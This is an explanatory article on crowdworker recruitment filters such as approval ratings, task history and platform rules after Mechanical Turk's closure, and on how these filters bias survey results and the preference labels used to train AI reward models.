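# Recruitment filters for crowdworkers: how approval ratings and task history change the sample, and what this does to human feedback data

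## How online workers are recruited, rated and paid

Researchers who run online experiments and surveys, and companies that need data labelled, usually find participants through a platform that advertises the task and passes on the payment. The people who do these small paid tasks are called crowdworkers, or workers. The researcher or company that posts a task, and approves or rejects the work, is called the requester. Requesters usually restrict who may take part by setting recruitment filters, which are conditions a worker must meet before seeing or taking a task. Typical filters concern how often other requesters approved the worker's past submissions, how many tasks the worker has completed, and where the worker lives.

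Requesters set filters to keep out careless answers. Filters also change which kinds of people remain, which can alter an experiment's results or the behaviour of an AI system trained on the workers' judgements. Most of the evidence comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that opened in 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026. On its successors, as on Mechanical Turk, the requester inspects finished work and decides whether to pay.

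### One task, from posting to payment

To run a survey on Mechanical Turk, a requester, such as a psychologist, funded an account, wrote a title and description, set a price and posted the survey as a "human intelligence task" (HIT), Amazon's term for a unit of paid work. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* explains that every active worker could take a HIT by default. The requester could restrict it by adding conditions, each consisting of an attribute, a comparison and a value, such as an approval rating of at least 95%. Workers had to meet every condition, so a requester who set separate conditions for residence in the United States and residence in Canada got no workers. The requester also chose whether ineligible workers could see the task. Under the default setting they could read it but not accept it, and under the strictest setting it didn't appear in their search results.

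An eligible worker accepted the task, followed a link to the survey, answered it, and copied a short code from the last page back into Mechanical Turk to prove they had finished. The requester then either approved the submission, which moved the payment from the requester's account to the worker's, or rejected it, which left the worker unpaid. If the requester did nothing, the system approved the work after a delay the requester had set in advance, according to Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work*. The requester could reverse a rejection within 30 days of the submission.

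Whatever the outcome, it went into a permanent record tied to the worker's ID. The most common filters use this record, so it matters how carefully each task was reviewed. Often the review was minimal. Litman, Robinson and Abberbock (2016), in *TurkPrime.com*, say that for the vast majority of tasks it consisted of checking the completion code. They developed TurkPrime, a tool for running studies on Mechanical Turk, and their company now trades as CloudResearch. The code appeared on the last page of the survey, so workers who clicked through at random received it too.

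### Approval rating and completion count

The approval rating is the share of a worker's past submissions that requesters approved:

$$\text{approval rating} = 100 \times \frac{\text{approved submissions}}{\text{all submissions}}$$

CloudResearch's *Participant Approval Ratings* gives the example of a person who completed 500 projects and had 5 rejected, for an approval rating of 99%. The completion count is the numerator of that rating, the number of submissions that requesters approved. It ignores task size, so transcribing one receipt and finishing a half-hour survey each add one.

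Amazon's documents give conflicting definitions of a worker's approval rating. The guide to selecting workers describes it as covering work a person has done "for you", meaning the requester who sets the filter. *QualificationRequirement*, the technical reference for the same feature, bases it on all the assignments the worker has submitted, using data from the whole marketplace. The technical reference is almost certainly right, because under the guide's definition a first-time requester would have found every worker at 100%, and the filter would have excluded no one.

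Because a single rejection moves a short record by many percentage points, Amazon fixed the approval rating at 100% for any worker with fewer than 100 submissions. A worker with 99 submissions, 49 of them rejected, therefore had a displayed rating of 100%. After one more approved submission, the rating became 51% by Amazon's definition. This matters when interpreting older studies, because a requester who asked only for "at least 95%" admitted every newcomer, good or bad. Amazon advised requesters to keep newcomers out by also requiring a completion count above 100.

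Mechanical Turk requesters could also filter workers by the country or US state in their mailing address. They could write a qualification test, a trial task that candidates had to pass before getting the main one, and supply an answer key so the system could grade it. For an extra fee, they could restrict a task to "Masters", workers whom Amazon had selected for good performance over thousands of tasks. The Masters were an early example of a pre-screened pool, a group that a platform or third party has tested and admitted in advance.

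### What a rejection costs the worker

The lost payment is often small, since many tasks paid only a few cents. The damage to the rating can matter more. A worker needs 19 approvals for every rejection to stay at 95%, 49 to stay at 98%, and 99 to stay at 99%. Rejections can also come in bulk. If a worker with 1,000 approvals and no rejections does 60 short tasks for one requester, who rejects them all, the worker's rating drops to 94.3%. The worker can then no longer take tasks that require 95%, and needs another 140 approvals in a row, all from requesters with looser conditions, to qualify again. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) lists mass rejections among the problems that workers brought to Turkopticon, the worker-run group where Kauffman was an organiser.

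The World Economic Forum's *Digital Labour Platforms Impact Working Conditions. Here's How* (2020) cites an International Labour Organization survey, with data from 2017, in which nearly nine in ten crowdworkers had had work rejected without pay. Many thought the rejections unfair. In the same survey, 88% wanted more work, on average 12 more hours a week, so losing access to tasks would have hurt most of them.

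Amazon told requesters to reject only work that plainly showed no effort, and not to punish workers for unclear instructions or honest mistakes. It gave workers no equivalent way to rate requesters, so they built their own on outside websites, where they warned each other about requesters who rejected work unfairly or paid late. Amazon also noted in its guidance that most workers "zealously guard their approval rating" and avoid requesters they consider unfair. A high rating may therefore reflect skill in choosing requesters as well as care in answering.

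### Attention checks and data quality

An attention check is a question with a known right answer, placed in a task to catch people who are not reading. Prolific, one of the main platforms now in use, explains its policy in *Why do you need checks in your study?* It allows questions that tell participants exactly which answer to click, and nonsensical statements that no attentive person could agree with, such as one about swimming across the Atlantic to work every day. Researchers may reject a participant for failing one attention check in a study shorter than five minutes, or at least two in a longer study. They may not reject anyone for failing a comprehension check, which tests whether a participant has understood the instructions. *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* defines the purpose of attention checks more exactly, as identifying participants whose responses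 are free of measurement error. Such error can come from carelessness or from missing the part of the experiment that was supposed to have an effect.

Researchers cannot observe attention directly, so they judge the quality of a sample from participants' answers. The most obvious measure is the share of participants who pass attention checks. Researchers also check whether answers are consistent. People who agree that they talk a lot should disagree that they rarely talk, so the two answers should correlate negatively across a sample. Random clicking would pull that correlation towards zero, while people who give the same answer to everything push it above zero. Kay (2025) gave 27 such pairs of opposing statements to workers on three platforms. Over 96% of the pairs correlated positively on Mechanical Turk, while most correlated negatively on the other two platforms. Another test is whether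 a sample reproduces a known effect. In reviewing earlier work, Peer and colleagues mention the "Asian disease problem", in which people choose differently between the same two health programmes depending on whether the text counts lives saved or deaths. Inattentive answering (responding without reading or thinking) shrinks such effects. If the wording normally shifts choices by 50 percentage points and a fifth of the sample answers at random, the expected shift is 40. However, a small effect doesn't prove carelessness, because participants who have seen the problem before may also react to it less.

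### From raters to reward models

Some of these workers are raters, people who judge the outputs of AI systems. In a common version of the job a rater reads a prompt and two answers to it, and picks the better answer. The record of that choice is a preference label. Developers collect many such labels and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and gives back a score $r$. Training adjusts the scores so that they predict the raters' choices, usually through this formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

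$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85, but it is zero if a different 100 raters split evenly. The developer then uses the reward model to evaluate another model or to train it to give high-scoring answers more often, so the original raters' choices affect answers that none of them saw.

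### The closure of Mechanical Turk, and what remains

Amazon stopped taking new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026, and the marketplace's closure was publicly announced in late August. Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) confirms that the marketplace shut permanently on 30 September, and that requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject outstanding work before the system approved the rest. The closure also removed Mechanical Turk workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two other Amazon services that customers used to label data and arrange human review.

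Mechanical Turk had been shrinking for years. Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) notes that this figure was not recent, and cites a worker organiser who said that many had already moved to competitors. The article names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific as companies that now recruit people to train models. For academic studies, the main alternatives are Prolific and Connect, which CloudResearch launched in July 2022.

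Prolific offers several hundred filters. Most rely on what participants report about themselves, such as first language, employment, religion and political affiliation. Prolific verifies age and country of residence, and bases a few other filters on activity on the site, including approval rate, date of joining and participation in earlier studies. Only the questions on age and country are compulsory, so a filter based on any other question also excludes people who left it blank. Prolific's *Finding the right participants* describes further options, including researchers' own screening questions and groups of experts that Prolific has assembled. In 2016 Prolific introduced a filter that sets a minimum or maximum number of past studies. Damer (2016), in *New prescreening filter*, presented it as a remedy for non-naive participants, people who have already encountered the same or a similar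 task.

Connect also has an approval-rating filter, along with demographic and lifestyle filters. CloudResearch says that it vets everyone for honesty and attention at sign-up, and that only participants with strong approval ratings stay active. By this account, a researcher who sets an approval filter on Connect is choosing among people who have already passed one. The companies' descriptions don't establish how well either platform's screening works compared with Mechanical Turk's.

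Mechanical Turk's records do not carry over to any of these platforms. Online labour platforms typically prevent users from transferring their ratings elsewhere, according to Ciotti, Hornuf and Stenzhorn in *Lock-In Effects in Online Labor Markets*. Rebuilding a reputation can be prohibitively expensive for the worker, according to Corten, Kas and colleagues (2023) in *The role of contextual and contentual signals for online trust*. Someone with 20,000 approved tasks on Mechanical Turk joins Prolific with none, so filters based on task history there would class this person as a beginner.

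Approval ratings measure different things on different platforms because each platform has its own rules for rejecting work. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* forbids rejection for low accuracy on a researcher's own measure, and allows it for speed only when the participant finished three standard deviations faster than the mean. If the mean is ten minutes and the standard deviation is four, the cut-off is minus two minutes, so no one can be rejected for speed. Prolific also limits the number of rejections in each study, and a researcher can ask a participant to withdraw a submission, unpaid, instead of rejecting it. CloudResearch's *My Submission Was Rejected. What Can I Do?* accepts broader grounds, including failure to follow instructions, and leaves disputes to the two parties. Connect normally caps rejections at 20% of a study's participants, and CloudResearch's *Manage Participants*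 describes a "Reject and Pay" button, which lowers a person's rating but still pays them. A requester who copies "at least 95% approval" from an old Mechanical Turk study into either platform is therefore applying a different filter.

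## Deciding whose answers are wanted and how a filter can bias them

Before setting any filter, a requester needs to decide whose answers the result should describe. This group, called the target population, might be all adults in a country, people in full-time work, or the users of a particular chatbot. An average is biased only relative to some target, so a filter that is harmless in one study can seriously bias the results of another.

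*MTurk Research* (Aguinis, Villamor and Ramani, 2021) makes deciding on the target population its first recommendation. It advises researchers to compare that population with the available workers, and to report the sample's characteristics instead of assuming it resembles earlier samples. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research* (Keith, Tay and Harms, 2017) suggests that a sample's fit with the study's aims may matter more than its resemblance to the national population. It reviewed 250 Mechanical Turk samples and found that about half of the workers were unemployed or worked part time. Such a pool suits research on job-hunting but is a poor match for research on full-time employees, where a filter on employment brings the sample closer to the target.

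Leaving the target population undefined doesn't remove the risk of bias. In 2006 about 170,000 people answered 21minuten.nl, a Dutch web survey that anyone could join. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, notes that the survey had no defined target population. If the target was all Dutch adults, only 1.3% of them took part, and Bethlehem calculated that the worst possible bias was about 13 times that of an official survey with a 70% response rate.

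Descriptions of AI training data can be just as vague. In its 2023 report on Gemini, Google said it considered diversity of gender, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data work. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found it unclear whether this applied to preference labels, and found no specific information on how raters were screened or trained. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends borrowing from survey practice by defining the target population and then recruiting with a quota for each group.

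The workers who take a task are a selected group even before the requester adds a filter, because they heard of the platform, joined it, were available and chose this task over others. If the target population is wider than the platform's membership, the unfiltered sample may already be biased, and a filter can increase or reduce that bias.

### Right answers and opinions

How much the target population matters depends on the task. A requester who wants receipts transcribed needs correct figures, whoever types them. But a requester who asks which of two policies people favour is measuring the participants' own opinions, so the result depends on who takes part.

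One way to tell these tasks apart is to imagine two careful workers who disagree. If one of them must be wrong, the task has a right answer and the requester should recruit for accuracy. If neither has made a mistake, excluding people like either of them changes the result.

Some questions about AI outputs have a right answer, such as whether a summary contains a wrong date, while others are a matter of taste, such as which of two summaries is nicer to read. Even on matters of taste, raters who follow a detailed rubric are applying someone else's standard. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes this as a common way to collect "preference" data. For its own dataset, 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India were told to rely only on their own opinions. A filter that changed the mix of raters would probably do more damage to that dataset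 than to one built on a rubric.

Bethlehem warns that survey respondents may never have thought about a topic before being asked about it, so they form an opinion on the spot and might answer differently another day. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the same concern about preference labels and argues that developers should establish whether raters have stable preferences before deciding how to combine them. It proposes checking how consistent each person's answers are. An attention check wouldn't detect the problem, since someone can read every word and still have no settled view.

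### The bias of a filtered average

Suppose a requester wants to know what share of the target population prefers answer X, but collects answers only from people who pass a filter. The bias is

$$E[Y \mid S=1] - E[Y] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,Y)}{P(S=1)}$$

Here $Y$ is a person's true answer, 1 if they prefer X and 0 if they don't. $S$ is 1 if the person passes the filter and 0 if they fail. $E[Y]$ is the share of the target population that prefers X, $E[Y \mid S=1]$ is the share that prefers X among people who pass, and $P(S=1)$ is the share of the population that passes. The covariance between passing and preferring X is $\mathrm{Cov}(S,Y) = E[SY] - E[S]E[Y]$. It is positive when people who pass are more likely to prefer X than people who fail.

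The formula follows from the definition of an average. Multiplying $Y$ by $S$ turns the answers of everyone who fails into zeros, so the average among those who pass is $E[SY]/P(S=1)$. Subtracting $E[Y]$ gives the right-hand side. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives the result for samples of any kind and stresses that it is exact and requires no assumption about how people entered the sample.

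For a pass-or-fail filter, the same quantity has a form that is easier to use:

$$\text{bias} = \text{share excluded} \times (\text{average of those who pass} - \text{average of those who fail})$$

Bethlehem uses this version for people without internet access, whom a web survey cannot reach. If a filter excludes 30% of the population, and 60% of those who pass prefer X compared with 40% of those who fail, the bias is 0.3 × 20, or 6 percentage points.

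A filter causes no bias if it excludes no one, or if those who pass and those who fail have the same average answer to the question being asked. The two groups can still differ in other ways, such as age and income. Fan (2013), in *Reconceptualizing Survey Representativeness for Evaluating and Using Nonprobability Samples*, concludes that representativeness is a property of each question rather than of the sample. Fan took a telephone survey of 1,959 Americans, 77% of whom used the internet, and compared the internet users' answers with everyone's. The estimated bias exceeded 5 percentage points for having a job and for having a high income, but Fan found no bias for optimism or for identifying as a Democrat. The same filter could therefore bias the answers to one question and not to another in the same survey.

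Different groups sometimes agree in judgements relevant to AI. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), each scenario went to ten people, who picked the preferable action. People of different nationalities, ages and genders were similarly likely to choose actions that showed a particular trait. A filter that shifted the sample's demographics would have changed those results little, but the results are not evidence about filters on task history.

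A requester can't calculate the bias from the filtered sample, because the excluded people's answers are missing. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) explain in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* that estimating such bias generally takes either outside information or modelling assumptions. Reweighting the sample, for example, relies on knowing which characteristics matter and how common they are in the target population.

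### An example with 1,000 workers

The formula describes true answers, and Meng notes that it applies only where the recorded answers can be trusted, which isn't the case when workers answer inattentively. A filter can then reduce the error from inattentive answers while adding error from who is selected. A small example shows how large each error might be.

Suppose the target population is 1,000 workers. Of these, 700 are experienced, 630 of them attentive, and 300 are new, 210 of them attentive. Answer X is the preference of 60% of the experienced workers and 40% of the new ones. Inattentive workers have the same preferences as the rest of their group but choose between X and the alternative at random, so half of them pick X. The true share of workers who prefer X is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40%, or 54%.

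With no filter, 378 attentive experienced workers, 84 attentive new workers and 80 of the 160 inattentive workers choose X, which is 542 out of 1,000, or 54.2%. If the requester admits only experienced workers, 378 attentive and 35 inattentive workers choose X, which is 413 out of 700, or 59%. This filter raises the attentive share of the sample from 84% to 90% but makes the estimate much worse. If the requester could remove every inattentive worker and no one else, the result would be 462 out of 840, or 55%.

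The table repeats the calculation for two other sets of opinions.

| Workers admitted | Share attentive | Experienced 60%, new 40% (truth 54%) | Both groups 80% (truth 80%) | Experienced 80%, new 60% (truth 74%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 84% | 54.2% | 75.2% | 71% |
| Experienced only | 90% | 59% | 77% | 77% |
| Attentive only | 100% | 55% | 80% | 75% |

In the first set of opinions, the experience filter excludes 90 inattentive new workers, but it also excludes 210 attentive ones and keeps 70 inattentive experienced workers. Losing the new workers' opinions raises the estimate by 6 points. The remaining random answers lower it by 1 point, so it ends up 5 points too high.

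Even the perfect attention filter removes some people whose opinions the requester wants. New workers are inattentive more often, so their share of the sample falls from 30% to 25%, and the estimate rises by a point. A requester who could get those 90 people to read the question properly would get a better estimate than one who excluded them.

Excluding new workers can bias the results only if their opinions differ from those of experienced workers. If the two groups have the same opinions, random answers are the only source of error, and both filters help. The same is true of tasks with a right answer, if the two groups are equally accurate when they pay attention. For example, if these 1,000 workers choose between two labels for an image, and the attentive always choose correctly while the inattentive guess, accuracy is 92% with no filter, 95% with experienced workers only and 100% with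 attentive workers only.

An unfiltered sample can still give a wrong result, and its 54.2% is nearly exact partly by luck. Random answers to a two-way choice pull the result towards 50%, and the true figure happened to be close to that. The random answers also moved the experienced group down from 60% to 59% and the new group up from 40% to 43%, so the errors mostly cancelled. In the last column, the gap between the groups is still 20 points, but X is more popular with both. There the unfiltered result is 3 points too low and the result with the experience filter is 3 points too high, so neither is more accurate.

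The 20-point gap is invented for the example. Actual differences between experienced and new workers come later, with the filters on task history.

### When an average is wrong but an effect is right

Many researchers who recruit online want to measure the effect of a change rather than the average answer. For example, they randomly assign participants to read a message or not, then compare the two groups. The bias formula still applies, with $Y$ as the message's effect on each person. The filter then biases the estimate only if the average effect differs between people who pass the filter and people who fail.

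Suppose the message raises support for X by 10 points in both groups, from 60% to 70% among experienced workers and from 40% to 50% among new ones. Ignoring inattention, a study of only experienced workers overstates support by 6 points but measures the effect correctly. The reverse can also happen. If support without the message is 50% in both groups, and the message adds 5 points among experienced workers and 25 among new ones, the filtered study measures the starting level correctly. But it finds an effect of 5 points, when the average across all 1,000 workers is 11.

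In *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference*, Imai, King and Stuart (2008) explain that selection adds no error to an experimental effect if the sample includes the whole population, if the average effect is the same inside and outside the sample, or if the researcher redefines the population as the people in the sample. The last option is legitimate but answers a narrower question. One of their examples is a trial that randomly assigned 237 women with breast cancer to one of two kinds of surgery. The women had to be willing and able to travel to the US National Institutes of Health for follow-up, which could have made them unusual. A later study of patients in ordinary medical practices found that the trials' results held there too.

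For survey experiments, the best evidence here that effects carry over between samples comes from Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*. They compared 27 experiments on nationally representative US samples with repeats on Mechanical Turk. Earlier work had found that the average effects matched well despite the different mix of people. To find out why, they estimated effects separately by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party. The two versions had statistically significant differences in 59 of 393 comparisons, and never showed significant effects in opposite directions. Within each experiment, most groups responded about equally, which explains why the mix of people made little difference.

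*Errata on Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)*, a correction note from 2026, gives the number of observations in these analyses as 69,599, where the paper had reported 101,745 survey responses. The estimates and conclusions stand. More serious limits are that many of the groups were small, so the comparisons could have missed moderate differences, and that most of the experiments were about social and political attitudes. The study also compared Mechanical Turk with the general public, rather than filtered workers with unfiltered ones. Its results suggest that a filter that shifts age or education is fairly harmless for this kind of experiment. They are weaker evidence about filters on experience, because the researchers had no measure of which participants were non-naive.

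Comparisons over time can also benefit, because subtracting one estimate from another removes any bias that stays constant. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, studied a survey that recruited about 25,000 people a week through Facebook in India in 2021. Even after weighting, 74% of its respondents had been to college, compared with 13% of Indian adults. The survey overstated the share of adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 37 percentage points on average, while a telephone survey with about 2,700 respondents a week was off by 14. The Facebook survey did better at estimating changes in vaccination from one period to the next. The American version of the survey also estimated the difference between women and men more accurately than the overall level.

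All of this assumes that the filter is applied before the experiment starts. If the treatment affects who stays in the sample, the researcher is comparing two different sets of people, as Mathur and Shpitser (2024) explain in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*. Recruitment filters avoid that problem, but exclusions made during or after the experiment may not.

### Bias against sampling error

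A requester also has to consider sampling error, the chance variation that comes from asking some people and not others. The usual way to weigh the two is the mean squared error:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A share $p$ estimated from $n$ randomly chosen people has variance $p(1-p)/n$. Recruiting more people reduces this variance but not the bias.

This example uses the first set of opinions again, but with a much larger pool in the same proportions. The bias is 5 points with the experience filter and 0.2 points without a filter. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) changes with the number of participants as follows.

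| Participants | No filter | Experienced only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 7.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 5.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |

About 100 unfiltered participants give as accurate an estimate as an unlimited number of experienced ones. A larger study of experienced workers is also more misleading, because its small margin of error makes the wrong estimate look reliable. With 100 experienced workers, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 69%, which includes the true 54%. With 10,000, it runs from 58% to 60% and excludes the true value.

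Meng found this on a national scale in surveys before the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to the survey was only about −0.005, yet 2.3 million responses were no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. By the same measure, Yang and colleagues estimated that the 25,000 Indian responses in a typical week were only as accurate as a random sample of 2 people. These surveys had their own selection problems and did not filter people by task history, but the same arithmetic applies to samples that are filtered that way.

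The trade-off can also favour a filter, especially in a small experiment. Random answers shrink measured effects, so a message that moves attentive people by 10 points in both groups has a measured effect of 8.4 points with no filter, 9 with experienced workers and 10 with attentive workers only. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size, so a study with no filter needs about 15% more people than one restricted to experienced workers, and about 42% more than one with only attentive workers. If a requester has good reason to think that the groups respond alike, the filter saves money with little risk of bias. If not, paying for 15% more people is an inexpensive way to avoid that risk.

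A large number of labels in AI training data can hide both sampling error and bias. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) observes that many preference judgements come from a very small pool of people, sometimes inside the developer's own organisation. If 40 raters supply 10,000 labels, the sample is still 40 people, and the standard error on the share who prefer one style of answer is about 8 percentage points. The same review describes a dataset with more than 13,000 volunteers, 89.1% of them men. Sampling error would be tiny, but if men and women differed by 10 points on some question, the sample would miss the average of an evenly split population by about 4 points. Adding more volunteers in the same proportions wouldn't reduce that bias.

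## Setting a minimum approval rating

A minimum approval rating is often the first filter a requester sets, and on Mechanical Turk the usual minimum was 95%. Such a filter improves a sample only if careless workers have lower ratings than careful ones. That requires requesters to reject careless work, which they seem to have rarely done on Mechanical Turk.

### How a threshold treats short and long records

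To keep a rating of at least $t$, a worker with $R$ rejections needs $A$ approvals, where

$$A \geq R \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A worker with 5,000 approvals can have 263 rejections and still meet a 95% threshold, or 50 and still meet a 99% threshold. A worker with nine approvals and one rejection has a rating of 90%, and would need 10 more approvals in a row to reach 95%, or 90 in a row to reach 99%.

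A strict threshold is therefore hardest on newer workers, even if they are just as careful as everyone else. Imagine that requesters mistakenly reject one in 200 of a careful worker's submissions. After 100 submissions a 99% threshold allows one rejection, and about 9% of careful workers will have had more than that. After 1,000 submissions it allows ten, and only about 1% will have had more. A 95% threshold excludes almost none of these workers at either stage. (This assumes that mistakes are independent of each other. A mass rejection by one requester does far more damage to a short record than to a long one.)

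Amazon gave workers a fixed 100% approval rating until their hundredth submission, which protected newcomers from the effect of early rejections. At that point, two rejections would put a worker below 99%. Other platforms may treat new workers differently, so a requester should find out what a new participant's rating means before filtering on it.

### What the rating measures when requesters are lenient

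Suppose a share $b$ of a worker's submissions are bad, and requesters reject a share $d$ of the bad ones and none of the good ones. Over a long record the rating will settle at

$$\text{approval rating} = 1 - b \times d$$

If half of a worker's submissions are bad and requesters reject one in ten of the bad ones, the worker's approval rating is 1 − 0.5 × 0.1, or 95%. The table gives the largest share of bad work a worker can submit and still meet each threshold.

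| Bad submissions that requesters reject | 95% threshold | 98% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Half | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| One in five | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| One in ten | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| One in twenty | 100% | 40% | 20% |

In the bottom row, a worker who never reads a question still has a rating of 95%.

Mistaken rejections make it even harder to tell workers apart. If requesters also reject 1% of good work, a faultless worker averages a 99% approval rating, and a worker whose submissions are half bad averages 94.5%. Everyone in between falls within those 4.5 points, so a few unlucky rejections can easily change the ranking of workers with short records.

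### The experiments behind the 95% threshold

Much of the case for a 95% minimum comes from two Mechanical Turk experiments published in 2014. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, describe that work as influential, and its recommendation was still circulating a decade later. The 2014 researchers chose 95% because it was Mechanical Turk's default setting, and they called it arbitrary.

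For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 458 American workers with approval ratings above 95% and 236 with ratings below that. Everyone filled in personality questionnaires for 50 cents. About 70% of each group were also given three attention checks. One was a question about favourite sports, with a long text that hid an instruction to ignore the question and click "Next". Another asked whether the participant had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television. The last asked what the survey was about, after telling participants to type "Psychology" instead of choosing the obvious answer.

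The two groups performed very differently:

| Measure | Rating above 95% | Rating below 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Failed at least one attention check | 2.6% | 33.9% |
| Reported a fatal heart attack | 0.4% | 16.4% |
| Reliability of the social desirability scale | 0.635 | 0.452 |
| Reliability of the self-esteem scale | 0.935 | 0.887 |
| Reliability of the need for cognition scale | 0.950 | 0.865 |

Reliability here means Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who score high on one question of a scale also score high on the others. The social desirability scale measures how much people tend to give answers that make them look good, and need for cognition is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

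The experiment also tested anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to influence a later estimate. Participants typed the last two digits of their phone number, said whether Africa had more or fewer countries than that, and then estimated how many it had. Among high-rated workers, those with larger digits gave larger estimates, as expected, whether or not the survey contained attention checks. Among low-rated workers, only those who passed every check showed the effect. A researcher who had sampled low-rated workers without checks would have concluded that anchoring didn't replicate.

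Some workers in the low-rated group also misreported their approval ratings, with 36% putting theirs above 95%.

The second experiment, a few months later, was meant to compare workers with approval ratings above 95% with workers below 90%, and workers with more than 500 completed tasks with workers who had fewer than 100. The researchers got 537 high-rated workers in less than two days. After ten days they had only 30 low-rated ones, despite reposting the task every day and raising the pay from 70 cents to a dollar. They dropped the comparison by rating and analysed only the high-rated workers, 269 with more than 500 completed tasks and 268 with fewer than 100.

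This time the attention checks were new. One showed a picture of six people, but the introduction included an instruction to answer "7". Of the workers with long records, 80.3% passed every check, against 70.9% of those with short records. The long-record group also had higher reliability on all three scales (0.70 against 0.576 on social desirability, 0.931 against 0.910 on self-esteem, and 0.951 against 0.912 on need for cognition).

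The researchers concluded that a high rating was sufficient for good data, and that requesters who filtered on it did not need attention checks. The second experiment does not fully support this conclusion. Between a fifth and a third of its high-rated workers failed a check, and those who passed had higher reliability on two of the three scales. If Amazon's rule for short records already applied at the time, most of the workers with fewer than 100 tasks counted as high-rated regardless of the quality of their work.

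The experiments provide little evidence about whether the filter changes a sample's opinions. In the first experiment, the two groups had similar ages and proportions of men and women, but the researchers couldn't compare the groups' personalities or self-esteem because the low-rated workers' answers were too unreliable.

They offered two explanations for the shortage of low-rated workers. Rejections might be driving bad workers off the platform, which would improve the remaining pool. Or requesters might be approving too much work, which would inflate ratings and might make attention checks necessary again. They thought the first explanation more likely.

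### A decade later

Shimoni and Axelrod tested the filter again between May and September 2024, on 1,331 American workers in a main experiment and a replication. They recruited one group without restrictions, one with approval ratings of at least 95%, and one made up of Amazon's Masters. The main experiment used eight statements about mobile phone use and a reworded version of each, so everyone in effect answered the questionnaire twice.

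It also contained five attention checks. Two were arithmetic problems, such as 17 − 12. Two were statements that any attentive person would agree with, for example that someone who ran a marathon in extreme heat is likely to be tired. The fifth said that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad, and respondents passed only if they chose the strongest disagreement.

| Main experiment | No restriction | At least 95% | Masters |
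|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 305 | 296 | 59 |
| Average age | 32.6 | 34.3 | 45.2 |
| Passed the sums and the two obvious statements | about 40% | about 40% | at least 90% |
| Passed all five checks | under 20% | under 20% | at least 90% |
| Average within-person correlation | about 0.1 | no more than about 0.2 | about 0.7 |

The last row compares each person's answers to the original statements with their answers to the reworded ones. Someone who reads both versions should answer them alike, which gives a correlation near 1, while random clicking gives one near 0. The correlation was slightly higher in the group with the 95% filter than in the unrestricted group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The replication, which used a questionnaire about boredom, gave similar results.

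Shimoni and Axelrod avoided Cronbach's alpha because careless workers can inflate it. If half of a sample clicks randomly between 1 and 2, and the other half between 6 and 7, alpha will be close to 1 even if nobody read the questions. This matters less for the 2014 results on self-esteem and need for cognition, because both scales mix positive and negative statements, so workers who give the same answer throughout lower alpha.

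Shimoni and Axelrod found 110 psychology papers from 2024 that used Mechanical Turk. Two-thirds set no requirement for worker quality, almost a quarter still used the old threshold of about 95% approval, and one required Mechanical Turk's Masters qualification.

### Why the two results differ

The studies made different comparisons. In 2014 the researchers compared high-rated workers with low-rated workers they had made a special effort to recruit. A requester who drops the filter instead samples from the open pool, in which low-rated workers may be rare.

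At the 2014 failure rates, the filter's benefit depends on how many workers are below 95%. If a tenth of the open pool were, 5.7% of an unfiltered sample would fail a check, and the filter would cut that to 2.6%. In one later open sample, 246 of 250 workers had ratings of at least 95%, and with that mix the filter would cut failures only from 3.1% to 2.6%. Excluding so few people can't do much harm either, because by the bias formula, excluding 1.6% of a population can't shift any percentage by more than 1.6 points.

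The pool had also changed. Shimoni and Axelrod point out that in 2019, when almost everyone already had a rating of 95%, data quality was high with or without the filter. The threshold probably excluded few workers by then, but the pool was good enough that researchers didn't need it to exclude more. By 2024 most of the pool was answering carelessly, and the threshold still let nearly everyone in.

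The 2024 checks were harder than the well-known ones in the first 2014 experiment, and workers failed if they only mildly disagreed with the cancer statement. The harder checks can't explain the whole gap, because at least 90% of Masters passed them. Unrestricted and 95% workers were also far behind Masters on the within-person correlations, which don't depend on the checks.

Shimoni and Axelrod set no minimum number of tasks in their 2024 study. Under Amazon's rule, their 95% group could include any number of newcomers with a displayed rating of 100%, so the study tests only the threshold and can't separate newcomers from experienced workers with inflated ratings.

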